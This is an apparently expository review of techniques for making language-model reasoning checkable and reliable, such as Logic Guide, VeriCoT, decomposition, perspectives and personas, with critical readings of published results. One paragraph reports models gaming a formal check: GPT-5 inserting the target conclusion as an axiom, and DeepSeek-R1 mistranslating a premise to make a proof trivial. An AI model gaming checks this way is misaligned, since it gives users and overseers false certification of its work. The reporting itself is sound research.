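Poesia and colleagues built Logic Guide, a tool that a model can call in the middle of its own reasoning. They tested it on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B, which are now several generations old, so the method is of more interest than the scores. The model writes freely until it opens a guided passage with a pair of square brackets. From there to the closing brackets, constrained decoding blocks everything that the guide does not allow. Formally, the guide is a function

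$$g : S^{*} \to \mathcal{P}(S)$$

where S is the set of possible strings, S* is the set of finite sequences of such strings, and P(S) is the collection of all subsets of S. It takes the guided passages written so far and returns the set of passages that may come next. The model chooses from that set according to its own probabilities.

In most guided passages, the model translates the problem into formal statements. It declares objects, properties and relations, states the assumptions as axioms, and sets a goal to prove or refute. The guide enforces only correct syntax in these passages, but this is still useful because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote malformed formulas in 11.5 percent of problems without the guide.

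Logic Guide is strictest in the passage marked "infer", where the model must write a conclusion that follows in one step from the axioms and the earlier conclusions. A theorem-proving program called Peano works out all the conclusions the model can choose from. In one problem, the mouse visits the tiger, anything that visits the tiger visits the mouse, and anything that visits the mouse is blue. The model can infer that the mouse visits itself, and only then that the mouse is blue. After each formal step, it writes the same thing in English. Logic Guide's action menu is much stricter than rStar's, since it changes after every inference and never contains an invalid one.

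Accuracy rose in most of the tests. On PrOntoQA, a set of problems that require chaining up to five rules, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to perfect scores with the guide. On ProofWriter, where the rules are random and often absurd, their accuracy rose from chance to about 80 percent. On 60 new problems about which calendar actions are permitted or obligatory, GPT-3 improved from 61.6 to 80.0 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66.7 to 78.3 percent. LLaMA gained 10 to 20 points on the PrOntoQA problems that contradict common sense or use made-up concepts. It lost accuracy on ProofWriter, where it often translated the same relation in two incompatible ways, and on the PrOntoQA problems that common sense alone could solve.

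Two other results matter more to the argument for checkable steps. When no valid inference remains, the guide writes "nothing" in the passage. The models then declined to answer in 78 percent of cases, although no example in the prompt had shown them how. Without the guide, only GPT-3.5 Turbo ever declined, in 9 percent of its predictions, and the models mostly presented guesses as deductions.

The other result comes from training LLaMA on its own solutions to PrOntoQA problems. Training on all unguided solutions with correct answers did not meaningfully improve accuracy, because so many of those answers were correct by luck. Training on guided solutions with correct answers raised accuracy from 72 to 80 percent after one round, and training only on those whose answers the guide had certified raised it to as much as 86 percent. In this experiment, certification was useful even where it did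 not change the answer, because it separated good training examples from bad ones.

### What a certificate covers

Logic Guide certifies that a formal conclusion follows from formal premises, but not that those premises translate the problem correctly. Poesia and colleagues say that a correct translation can't be guaranteed, because the problem is stated in ordinary language.

The truth-teller puzzle from the first section shows how much can go wrong in between. Let A, B and C stand for "A is a truth-teller" and so on. A correct translation of the three statements is

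$$A \leftrightarrow (C \to \neg B), \qquad B \leftrightarrow (A \leftrightarrow \neg C), \qquad C \leftrightarrow A$$

where ↔ means "if and only if", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The first arrow in each formula ties the speaker to the statement: truth-tellers say true things and liars say false ones. A hasty translator remembers the half about truth-tellers and writes "if the speaker is truthful, the statement holds", which turns each of those arrows into →. Now suppose that all three people lie. Every premise begins with "if this speaker is truthful", no speaker is, and so all the premises hold. Going through the eight possible assignments gives four that satisfy the weaker premises:

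| Who tells the truth | Fits "if and only if" | Fits "if" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | Yes |
| A only | No | Yes |
| A and B | No | Yes |
| A and C (the solution) | Yes | Yes |
| Any other combination | No | No |

If the question calls for an assignment consistent with the premises, the program may return "all three lie", and a checker will confirm it line by line. If the question calls for what follows from the premises, the program can't reach a conclusion, because the weaker premises don't settle whether any one of the three is honest. Reaching no conclusion is much safer, and it was the usual result of bad translations with Logic Guide.

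Translation errors sometimes lead to a false conclusion. Suppose the translator gets the double arrows right but drops the "not" from B's statement, so that B now claims that A and C are of the same type. C's statement implies this, so B tells the truth. Both steps are valid, but the answer is wrong. In the experiments by Poesia and colleagues, guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6 percent of solutions, mostly because of a missing negation.

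Some of these errors can be detected. Without the "not", the three premises contradict each other, so a consistency test would expose the mistake. The version with single arrows is consistent and would pass that test, but it has four solutions, and a puzzle of this kind should have one. Counting solutions would not help check a user's rules about email, because nobody knows in advance how many ways there should be to satisfy them.

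Newer models translate better, though not always faithfully. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them there. Lean is a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. When a model did both jobs in one pass and was free to choose its answer, 94 to 98 percent of its definite answers were correct. It tended to report "uncertain" when a proof failed, and Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic cheating.

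They then had the model translate in one stage and prove in another, and told it not to change the translation in the second stage. Accuracy fell from 70–87 percent to 59–76 percent. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 cases. The researchers classified 105 of these, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion it had to prove. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it sometimes distorted the translation in the first stage. In one problem, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to test was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof was valid and the answer matched the official label.

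Comparing the two stages is enough to catch an added axiom, and a stricter program could reject it. For the Olympic mistranslation there was nothing to compare, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed it.

Even with a perfect translation, checking each step leaves two smaller problems. The model can make valid inferences that bring it no nearer to the goal, which Poesia and colleagues list as one of their system's two main failure modes. It can also reject a valid conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly inferred that Sam was a sheep, then rejected this on the grounds that Sam was a snake and ended its attempt, although the problem didn't rule out Sam being both.

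### Checking steps after the model has written them

Logic Guide prevents invalid steps. Two methods from November 2025 instead examine steps after the model writes them. This approach is easier to add to an existing system but gives weaker guarantees.

*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write each inference as a JSON record with two premises, the rule it used and the conclusion. A reasoning engine then generates every conclusion that the target logic permits from those premises and scores the model's conclusion against the closest match. Training and prompting steer the model towards single-step reasoning, which the abstract describes as a constraint, but nothing blocks a bad step.

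The target is Non-Axiomatic Logic, which handles uncertain statements. Each statement carries a frequency and a confidence,

$$f = \frac{w_p}{w_p + w_n}, \qquad c = \frac{w_p + w_n}{w_p + w_n + 1}$$

where w<sub>p</sub> and w<sub>n</sub> are the amounts of evidence for and against it. Nine black ravens and one white one give "ravens are black" a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. The logic also permits induction. From "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" it allows the conclusion that birds are black, with its own frequency and confidence. A step can therefore be correct by the rules of this logic and still lead from true premises to a false conclusion, which Peano would never allow.

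The scoring is also more lenient than the word "checked" implies. Frequency and confidence are worth up to 25 points each, while the subject, the object, the type of relation, the rule and the list of evidence are worth 5 each. A conclusion with the wrong subject but no other errors would score 70 out of 75.

Even so, the models did badly. Li and colleagues trained three copies each of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 100 examples, then tested them on 100 two-step problems. Their best method combined the first step from one copy with the second step from another and kept the highest-scoring pair. In many settings, fewer than one answer in five counted as valid, even at fairly loose thresholds. The models are small and had little training, so the result is a poor guide to what larger ones could do. Li and colleagues also concede that they can't trace a stated premise back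 to the problem, so users have to read the premises themselves to spot invented ones.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger test of checking reasoning after it is written. The system translates an ordinary chain of thought, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, into logic one step at a time. A solver tests whether each step follows from what came before, and the chain passes only if every step does. If a step neither follows from the earlier steps nor contradicts them, a language model proposes the missing premises and the solver tries again. For example, "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth in 2005 without the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

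| | Chains that pass | Correct among those | Correct among the rest | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rules) | 45% | 94% | 61% | 76% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25% | 84% | 80% | 81% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% | 80% |

The "rest" column is calculated from the published figures. On ProofWriter, the check works as its supporters hope. Out of 1,000 answers, a user could accept the 450 or so that pass, about 27 of which would be wrong, and review the others. On biomedical questions, three quarters of the chains fail the check, and answers that pass are hardly more likely to be right than those that fail.

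The pass rate also depends heavily on the model that supplies the premises. Without it, the rate was 3.3 percent on ProofWriter, 2.9 percent on BioASQ and 0.6 percent on SARA. Ordinary reasoning leaves so much unstated that very little of it would pass if only steps that follow from the text were permitted. Feng and colleagues use another language model to judge whether the added premises are acceptable, so the check again depends partly on a model.

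### Turning a user's intent into rules

For plans, the important question is often whether the next action is allowed, and a program can answer that without a proof. *Constraints-of-Thought*, from October 2025, does this in tree search, with the pairs of intentions and executable rules described in the first section. A language model derives them from the user's stated strategy. Each rule κ assigns 1 or 0 to every possible action a in the current state s, and the search may only use

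$$A_\kappa(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) : \kappa(a) = 1 \,\}$$

where A(s) is the full set of actions.

An experiment on 100 examples from the board game Risk compared applying the rules during the search with filtering afterwards. With the same number of candidate actions, applying the rules during the search reduced the mismatch with the reference troop placements from 0.86 to 0.75, and the time per example from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. When the rules were applied only afterwards, an early violation had often already spoiled the plan.

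The main experiments compared the method with a chain of thought and with ordinary search. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with a lower score being better for Risk:

| | Risk, mismatch | 3D design code that runs | GSM8K | Math-500 | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.54 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 79.2% | 65.9% |
| Intentions and rules, no search | 0.60 | 94.5% | 96.1% | 79.2% | 64.1% |
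| Ordinary tree search | 0.76 | 94.5% | 95.0% | 82.2% | 65.1% |
| Tree search with rules | 0.51 | 95.5% | 96.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |

The 1,053 Risk examples show the clearest benefit over ordinary search. The check is also most reliable in Risk, because a short program can verify whether a plan puts five troops on a given territory. The gains on design code and Math-500 are about one percentage point, or two designs out of 200 and four or five problems out of 500. In the design and arithmetic tasks, language models do part of the validation, so calling a step "executable" is a weaker guarantee there. Writing out the rules without searching was no better than a chain of thought on Math-500 and was worse on Risk and GPQA, which suggests that the rules help mainly by narrowing a search.

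This guarantee has the same gap as Logic Guide's, except that the model can misstate the user's intentions rather than the premises. If the user wants to defend the north and the model writes a rule about the south, the program will enforce the southern rule. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the troop numbers in up to 30 percent of the rules, the plans got worse gradually. They count this as robustness, and it is, but the system would not alert a user that the rules were wrong. Enforcement isn't absolute either, because if none of the candidate actions satisfies the rule, the published algorithm applies a different filter and continues.

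Eighteen people also played Risk with the system and rated it higher for trust and transparency than versions that ignored or worked against the player's strategy. The higher ratings may be due more to the system following that strategy than to the format of the rules.

### Smaller questions in separate contexts

Formal checks only work on problems that can be translated into logic or code. For other problems, a more modest restriction is to make the model reason in steps small enough for a person to check. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares a chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into sub-questions. The model either asks and answers all the sub-questions in a single text or, in factored decomposition, answers each one in a fresh context without seeing the original question.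 For example, to find out whether one band formed before another, a model using factored decomposition finds each band's founding year separately, then compares the years.

The researchers were interested in faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. They tested it by planting a mistake in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed, and by having the user suggest a wrong answer. The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and one model, a relative of Claude 1.3:

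| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and made the answer depend far more on the written steps. It also kept the user's suggestion out of the sub-answers, because the model couldn't see the suggestion while it worked on them. The single-text version lost almost no accuracy, but it was more easily swayed by a suggestion than the plain chain of thought was. Greater dependence on the steps also has a drawback, because a mistake in one of them is more likely to spoil the answer. This may account for some of the lost accuracy.

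Poor sub-questions may also account for some of the lost accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write some that made no sense on their own, and they wondered whether further training might remove the tradeoff. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad sub-questions by checking every decomposition by hand. They ran nine models on 1,433 factual questions from six collections. Qwen2.5-72B gained accuracy on all six when it answered the sub-questions in separate calls, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, lost accuracy on five of the six, and lost 3.7 points on average across all six. The baselines differ, since GPT-5.1 answered the undivided question with its built-in reasoning, but the loss is close to the one from 2023 even though the sub-questions were now sound.

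Madhwal and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and it can't be inferred from their accuracy figures. *RFEval* (2026) gave reasoning models deliberately wrong reasoning and found no detectable link between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) likewise found no consistent association between its overall measure of unfaithfulness and correct answers. Flat accuracy therefore doesn't refute supporters of decomposition, but they can't promise that more faithful reasoning will produce correct answers more often.

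Madhwal and colleagues did find another use for the restricted version. They had each model answer a question directly and again through sub-questions, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two disagreed. This detected errors better than standard measures of uncertainty did. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct direct answers were in some tests more than 50 times as common where the two agreed as where they disagreed, although part of that ratio reflects how often a strong model gives the same answer both ways. The method needs no logic or translation, but it misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

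## The case for reasoning through several prescribed perspectives

Solving a problem in two ways exposes a mistake only if the two ways don't lead to the same mistake. Advocates of prescribed perspectives therefore have the model solve a problem in several deliberately different ways, hoping that each way fails on different problems, and then combine the answers. In this section, "reliability" mostly means accuracy, though one experiment also tests whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded.

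### When a vote corrects errors

Take a question with two possible answers and three perspectives that each choose the right one with probability p. A majority vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If their errors are independent, that happens with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three independent perspectives are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 78 percent of the time (0.343 for all three being right plus 0.441 for exactly two). At 60 percent each, the vote is right about 65 percent of the time. Three perspectives that always agree are only as accurate as one. Voting lowers accuracy when each perspective is right less than half the time. At 40 percent each, three independent perspectives produce a vote that is right about 35 percent of the time.

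A majority vote among three perspectives is more accurate when they fail on different problems than when their errors are independent. If each perspective fails on a different 30 percent of problems, at most one is wrong on any problem, so the vote is always right. If every failure is shared by exactly two perspectives, the vote is wrong on 45 percent of problems, and accuracy falls from 70 percent for a single perspective to 55 percent for the vote. The vote's accuracy therefore depends as much on how the errors overlap as on how accurate each perspective is.

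Overlap is also the reason to prescribe perspectives instead of sampling free reasoning several times. Repeated sampling averages out random errors, but it doesn't change the model's tendency on a particular question. If the model picks the right one of two answers 40 percent of the time, a vote over many samples will nearly always pick the wrong one. If a perspective raises that chance to 60 percent, the vote will nearly always be right. Perspectives are therefore worth prescribing only if they change which questions the model tends to get right.

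### Several perspectives in one answer

The arrangement that uses the least compute puts all the perspectives into a single prompt. *DiPT* (Just, Dabas et al., 2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo, a model now several generations old. For multiple-choice questions, each option serves as a perspective, and the model must explain whether each is possible before choosing. For open questions, the model lists some methods, solves the problem with each, and settles on an answer.

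In one example, the model must add the whole numbers from −27 up to, but not including, 27. The correct answer is −27, because all the other numbers cancel. The model answered 0 both with a standard prompt and with a chain of thought. Under DiPT it tried three methods. The formula for an arithmetic series gave −27.5 because the model counted 55 terms instead of 54. Pairing opposites and adding directly both gave −27. The model chose −27 and described the result as "consistent" despite the −27.5.

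The tests used 300 questions from each collection and averaged three runs. Just and colleagues also had a program paraphrase the questions five ways:

| | Chain of thought | With DiPT | Chain of thought, paraphrased | With DiPT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about a text) | 79 | 82 | 70 | 80 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 88 | 91 | 83 | 89 |
| SST-5 (sentiment of film reviews) | 83 | 91 | 82 | 90 |

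A three-point gain amounts to only nine questions, so the first two rows are weak evidence of better accuracy. The large gain on SST-5 was measured with a lenient score that accepts either of two labels. The effect of paraphrasing the questions is more interesting because plain chain of thought lost nine points on CosmosQA while DiPT lost two, even though some of the automatic paraphrases had changed the meaning of the question.

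DiPT also did at least as well as a vote over five sampled chains of thought. On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning about a passage, one DiPT answer scored 87 percent and the vote scored 85. On GPQA, they tied at 60. Using DiPT inside each of the five chains raised the scores to 88 and 62. These differences are again small for 300 questions, but the results suggest that one longer answer can replace several separate ones.

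However, perspectives written in one text may be less independent, which would make a vote among them less useful. The time taken grew more slowly than the number of perspectives, and Just and colleagues suggest that earlier perspectives influence later ones and make them converge faster, whether or not the conclusion is right. If so, part of the time saving comes from this loss of independence.

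### Exchanging answers between two versions of a question

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Exchange of Perspective Prompting Enhances Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep two perspectives apart for at least one round. Here a perspective is a way of stating the question:

1. The model rewrites the question, usually by extracting its premises and the core question and joining them together.
2. It answers the original and the rewritten version separately.
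3. A program swaps the answers. It adds to each version a hint that the answer is near to the one from the other version, and the model tries again.
4. The process stops when the two versions produce the same answer, or when one version produces the same answer twice in a row.

In the bagel problem from rStar, the model might answer $8 for the original wording and $20 for the rewritten one, because in the second case it subtracted the price of only one bagel. The model then gets each version again, with the other version's answer as a hint. The process ends if both answers are now $8, but it would also end if both were $20. Agreement reached after a hint is weaker evidence than agreement in the first round.

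The closest comparison is progressive-hint prompting, an earlier method that feeds the model its own previous answers as hints without rewriting the question. With GPT-4 on MATH, the exchange scored 61.6 percent and progressive hints scored 53.9. With Qwen2.5-72B on OlympiadBench, a harder collection, the exchange scored 47.0, progressive hints 43.5, and a vote over sampled reasoning chains 43.1. The exchange took 4.2 interactions per problem on OlympiadBench, while progressive hints took 2.4. The advantage was smaller on easier arithmetic. Across six collections, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 85.3 percent with the exchange and 84.2 with progressive hints, and it did slightly worse with the exchange on GSM8K.

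Sun and Zhang also tested each version alone, and the results give the most direct support for the idea that different perspectives lead to different mistakes. Over the same six collections, the scores were 83.1 percent with the original questions, 81.7 with the rewritten ones, and 85.3 with both. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, they were 58.3, 57.5 and 64.2. Adding the rewritten questions improved the result even though they scored lower alone, which is expected if the two versions lead to different mistakes. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts, because progressive hints achieve part of it with one version. Adding the second version improves on that method by 1.1 points on average and 3.6 on AQuA.

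### A learned selector and a confidence threshold

*MIRAGE* (Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) starts from twenty perspectives that experts chose by hand, including algebraic, probabilistic, geometric, graph-based and game-theoretic ones. The choice of perspective could matter in a scheduling problem, for example. The rule "task A must come before task B" can be written algebraically as an inequality between start times, but a long schedule then becomes a large system of inequalities. If the tasks are instead drawn as points in a graph and the rules as arrows between them, a standard fast algorithm finds a valid order.

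A small model, the selector, learns which perspectives suit which questions. Lagzian and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The selector picks a subset of k perspectives, a second model answers the question from each, and a majority vote decides. The selector's reward is

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - 0.05 \cdot \frac{k}{20}$$

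A correct answer thus earns 0.98 with eight perspectives and 0.95 with all twenty, so the penalty affects the choice only between subsets that work about equally well. The selector ended up using about eight. On unseen questions, its choices scored 74.0 percent, almost the same as using all twenty (74.5 percent), while eight perspectives chosen at random scored 63.1 percent.

After training, the system works through the perspectives one at a time. The selector ranks them, and the answering model solves the problem from the first and states its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise the model tries the next perspective, with its previous answer and confidence in view, and if it never reaches the threshold, the system merges the answers it has. These are some of the results:

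| | Chain of thought | Vote over five varied prompts | MIRAGE | Perspectives used per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GSM8K | 85.5 | 77.4 | 96.2 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 89.0 | 1.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MATH500 | 80.0 | 84.2 | 82.4 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Game of 24 | 62.0 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MMLU-Pro | 55.8 | 55.2 | 83.8 | 2.14 |

The last column shows that combining perspectives can't explain these gains. Claude averaged 1.07 perspectives per GSM8K problem, so it used a second one on at most 7 percent of the problems, but it scored 10.7 points higher than with a chain of thought. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, ChatGPT-4o used a second perspective on at most 1 percent of problems and gained 14.4 points.

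A well-chosen single perspective might have produced the same improvement, and the baselines look too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 71.5 percent on GSM8K with a simple prompt, whereas the far smaller Phi3-mini scored 83.5 percent in rStar's experiments. MIRAGE's prompt requires the answer on its own line, and the ordinary prompt is looser, so part of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to score. Each result also comes from a single run.

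The tests with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K fit the theory better. The best single perspective scored 74.1 percent, less than an ordinary chain of thought, but merging all twenty perspectives scored 88.4 percent. The tests didn't include a vote over twenty unrestricted chains of thought, so it's unclear how much of that rise the perspectives caused.

It is also unclear how different the perspectives are in practice. In an example from Lagzian and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o gives a proof from each of the twenty perspectives that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The geometric proof, which builds a square layer by layer, is a real alternative to the algebraic one. The topological "proof" mentions nested sets and states that their Euler characteristic is n², which proves nothing. The question had already given the result and the model restated it in new vocabulary, so agreement between answers produced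 this way is no extra evidence that the result is correct.

### Expert personas

Users most often prescribe a perspective by assigning a persona, as in "You are an expert in algebra". Most tests compare one persona with none, so they measure whether a persona helps but not whether a model makes different mistakes under different personas.

Assigning a model a persona seldom improves accuracy much by itself. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) tested 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of open models and found no consistent benefit. Each persona's effect varied by question, and automatic methods couldn't reliably find the right one for each.

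*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Telling a model to act as an expert raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, gaining accuracy on 37 percent of tasks and losing it on none when the persona matched the topic of each question, such as "expert in ancient history". With narrower experts, such as one in Minoan civilization, Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22 percent of tasks and gained on half as many. Irrelevant details could lower accuracy more than expertise raised it. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

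Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas made models less accurate on factual questions. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short expert persona and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. When it was given a mathematics expert persona, its answer wrongly counted nine outcomes that add up to less than 3, when there is only one. Personas did improve tone, format and refusals. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that models refused on one benchmark from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

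Hu and colleagues also tested two smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Every persona raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt. This weakens the case for prescribing perspectives, because the content of the perspective made no difference. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes the effects of personas as varied and argues that accuracy alone can't capture them.

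Combining personas could help even when their average effect is near zero. If a persona helps on some questions and hurts on others, its answers could still be useful alongside those from other personas, provided there is a way to identify which answer to trust.

### Four strategies on the same puzzles

In a July 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues measured both halves of that condition, using reasoning strategies as the perspectives. They tested Phi-4 and R1-Distill, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on each TruthQuest puzzle with four strategy prompts and one prompt without a strategy. On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about who lives in which house, R1-Distill solved only about 15 percent, so they replaced it with Qwen3-8B.

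They first read 100 TruthQuest answers per prompt from each model to see whether the instruction changed the reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that used each strategy:

| | Phi-4, told to | Phi-4, not told | R1-Distill, told to | R1-Distill, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99 | 88 | 81 | 64 |
| Chain construction | 61 | 12 | 53 | 11 |
| Compound (building on intermediate conclusions) | 81 | 12 | 78 | 34 |
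| Concatenation (merging statements) | 55 | 17 | 32 | 2 |

Adherence to the prescribed strategy ranged from 32 to 99 percent, and models used every strategy more often when instructed to. The labeling criteria are fairly loose, since an answer counts as "compound" if it derives intermediate conclusions before the final one.

The accuracy figures barely moved. The last column below is a calculation from the published scores:

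| | No strategy | Supposition following | Chain construction | Compound | Concatenation | Oracle (at least one strategy right) | Expected if the four attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TruthQuest | 47.2 | 45.1 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 47.4 | 82.9 | 92.2 |
| R1-Distill, TruthQuest | 63.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| Phi-4, ZebraLogic | 27.3 | 26.6 | 25.1 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 37.7 | 70.0 |
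| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 32.0 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 78.0 |

With 2,400 puzzles, a TruthQuest score can vary by about a point either way by chance, so even chain construction's lead with Phi-4 is weak evidence. Phi-4 scored higher with a strategy than without one on the easier ZebraLogic puzzles (63 to 65 percent versus 58.6) but lower on the harder ones (9 to 13 percent versus 15.1), a difference the averages obscure.

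### How to read the oracle accuracy

Zhang and colleagues take the gap between 49.0 and 82.9 percent as a sign of how much Phi-4 could gain by choosing the right strategy for each puzzle. But four attempts at anything will succeed at least once more often than a single attempt will. If the four strategies were unrelated attempts with the accuracies in the table, the share of puzzles that at least one solved would be

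$$1 - (0.549 \times 0.510 \times 0.529 \times 0.526) \approx 0.92$$

The actual figure is lower, so it doesn't by itself show that the strategies complement each other.

Real attempts are never fully independent, because some puzzles are harder than others. Four samples from a single prompt would therefore be a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues sampled the no-strategy prompt four times per question and plotted how well merging those samples performed, but they didn't report an oracle accuracy or an overall vote accuracy for them.

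The strategies might contribute nothing to the gap. If Phi-4 had no chance of solving 14 percent of the puzzles and a 55 percent chance of solving each of the others, whatever the prompt, its accuracy would be 0.86 × 0.55, or 47.3 percent. With four independent attempts at each puzzle, it would solve 0.86 × (1 − 0.45<sup>4</sup>), or 82.5 percent, of them at least once, which is almost exactly the published oracle figure. The real spread of difficulty is unknown, so the strategies may still matter, but the oracle figure isn't enough to determine whether they do.

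Guessing also inflates oracle accuracy. A puzzle with three people has eight possible answers, so one random guess is right 12.5 percent of the time, but at least one of four random guesses is right 41 percent of the time.

On ZebraLogic, the strategies mostly succeed and fail on the same puzzles. For Qwen3-8B, choosing the best of the four strategies for each puzzle would score only 4.4 points higher than using the best single prompt throughout.

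### Merging the four answers

Oracle selection requires the correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues tried rules that don't. One takes a majority vote. Others pick the answer the model gave the highest probability, or the one with the lowest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread probability across possible tokens. Another uses R1-Distill as a verifier to check, after each chunk of about 100 words, whether the reasoning is correct so far, and picks the answer with the highest average score. Two hybrid rules take a majority vote and break ties using either probability or the verifier.

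| | Best single prompt | Majority vote | Highest probability | Lowest entropy | Verifier | Vote, then probability | Vote, then verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, TruthQuest | 49.0 | 54.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 57.3 | 55.8 |
| R1-Distill, TruthQuest | 63.4 | 68.4 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Phi-4, ZebraLogic | 27.3 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 | 32.9 | 32.8 |

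The best rule in each row gained 8 to 11 points on TruthQuest and 1 to 2.4 on ZebraLogic, but the best rule differed from row to row, and a user would have to pick one in advance. The verifier gained most on R1-Distill's own answers but did worse than the best single prompt on Phi-4's TruthQuest answers. Voting and using the verifier to break ties is the safest choice, since it improved on the best single prompt in all four rows.

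These gains are over a single answer, but they require generating at least four. A vote over four reasoning chains with no prescribed strategy might achieve as much, and Zhang and colleagues leave combining strategies with repeated sampling to future work. On the harder ZebraLogic puzzles, all six merging rules scored between 11.4 and 12.6 percent, below the 15.1 percent Phi-4 scored with a single answer and no prescribed strategy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the limit on output length cut off responses to the strategy prompts on puzzles with many clues.

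## The case for leaving the reasoning free

Action menus, checkable steps and prescribed perspectives all require someone to know in advance what good reasoning will look like, and supporters of free reasoning doubt that anyone does. rStar includes a rephrasing action, added after an analysis of the mistakes a model made on grade-school problems, but the next kind of problem may need an action that nobody has listed.

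Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't need a list of permitted moves, because rewarding the result makes useful moves more common even if nobody has named them. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, often stops to check a step or try an alternative, while DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, mostly works straight through. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, although their main findings count against free reasoning. The contrast illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it, because the two models' training differed in other ways too.

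In this section, "reliability" means accuracy, except where it concerns whether a program can read the output.

### What a model can't compute without room to reason

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems if it must pick its output from a finite list without reasoning first.

The class is called TC<sup>0</sup>, and it contains the problems that a certain kind of simple circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input gets. Each gate in the first layer counts the ones in part of the input, which is a row of ones and zeros, and outputs a one if the count reaches a set threshold. Gates in later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones. The layers can become wider for longer inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than some power of the input's length,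 and a simple program must be able to lay out the circuit for any length. Multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list are both in the class.

The proof has three steps:

1. To produce one token, a model passes the text through its layers once. An earlier proof had shown that a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit can do the same computation, provided that the model's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input.
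2. If the permitted outputs form a finite list, one of them is the longest. A yes-or-no answer might take one token and the name of a disease ten, whatever the length of the question.
3. Ten copies of a circuit with a fixed number of layers, placed one after another, still have a fixed number of layers. The whole answer is therefore within TC<sup>0</sup>.

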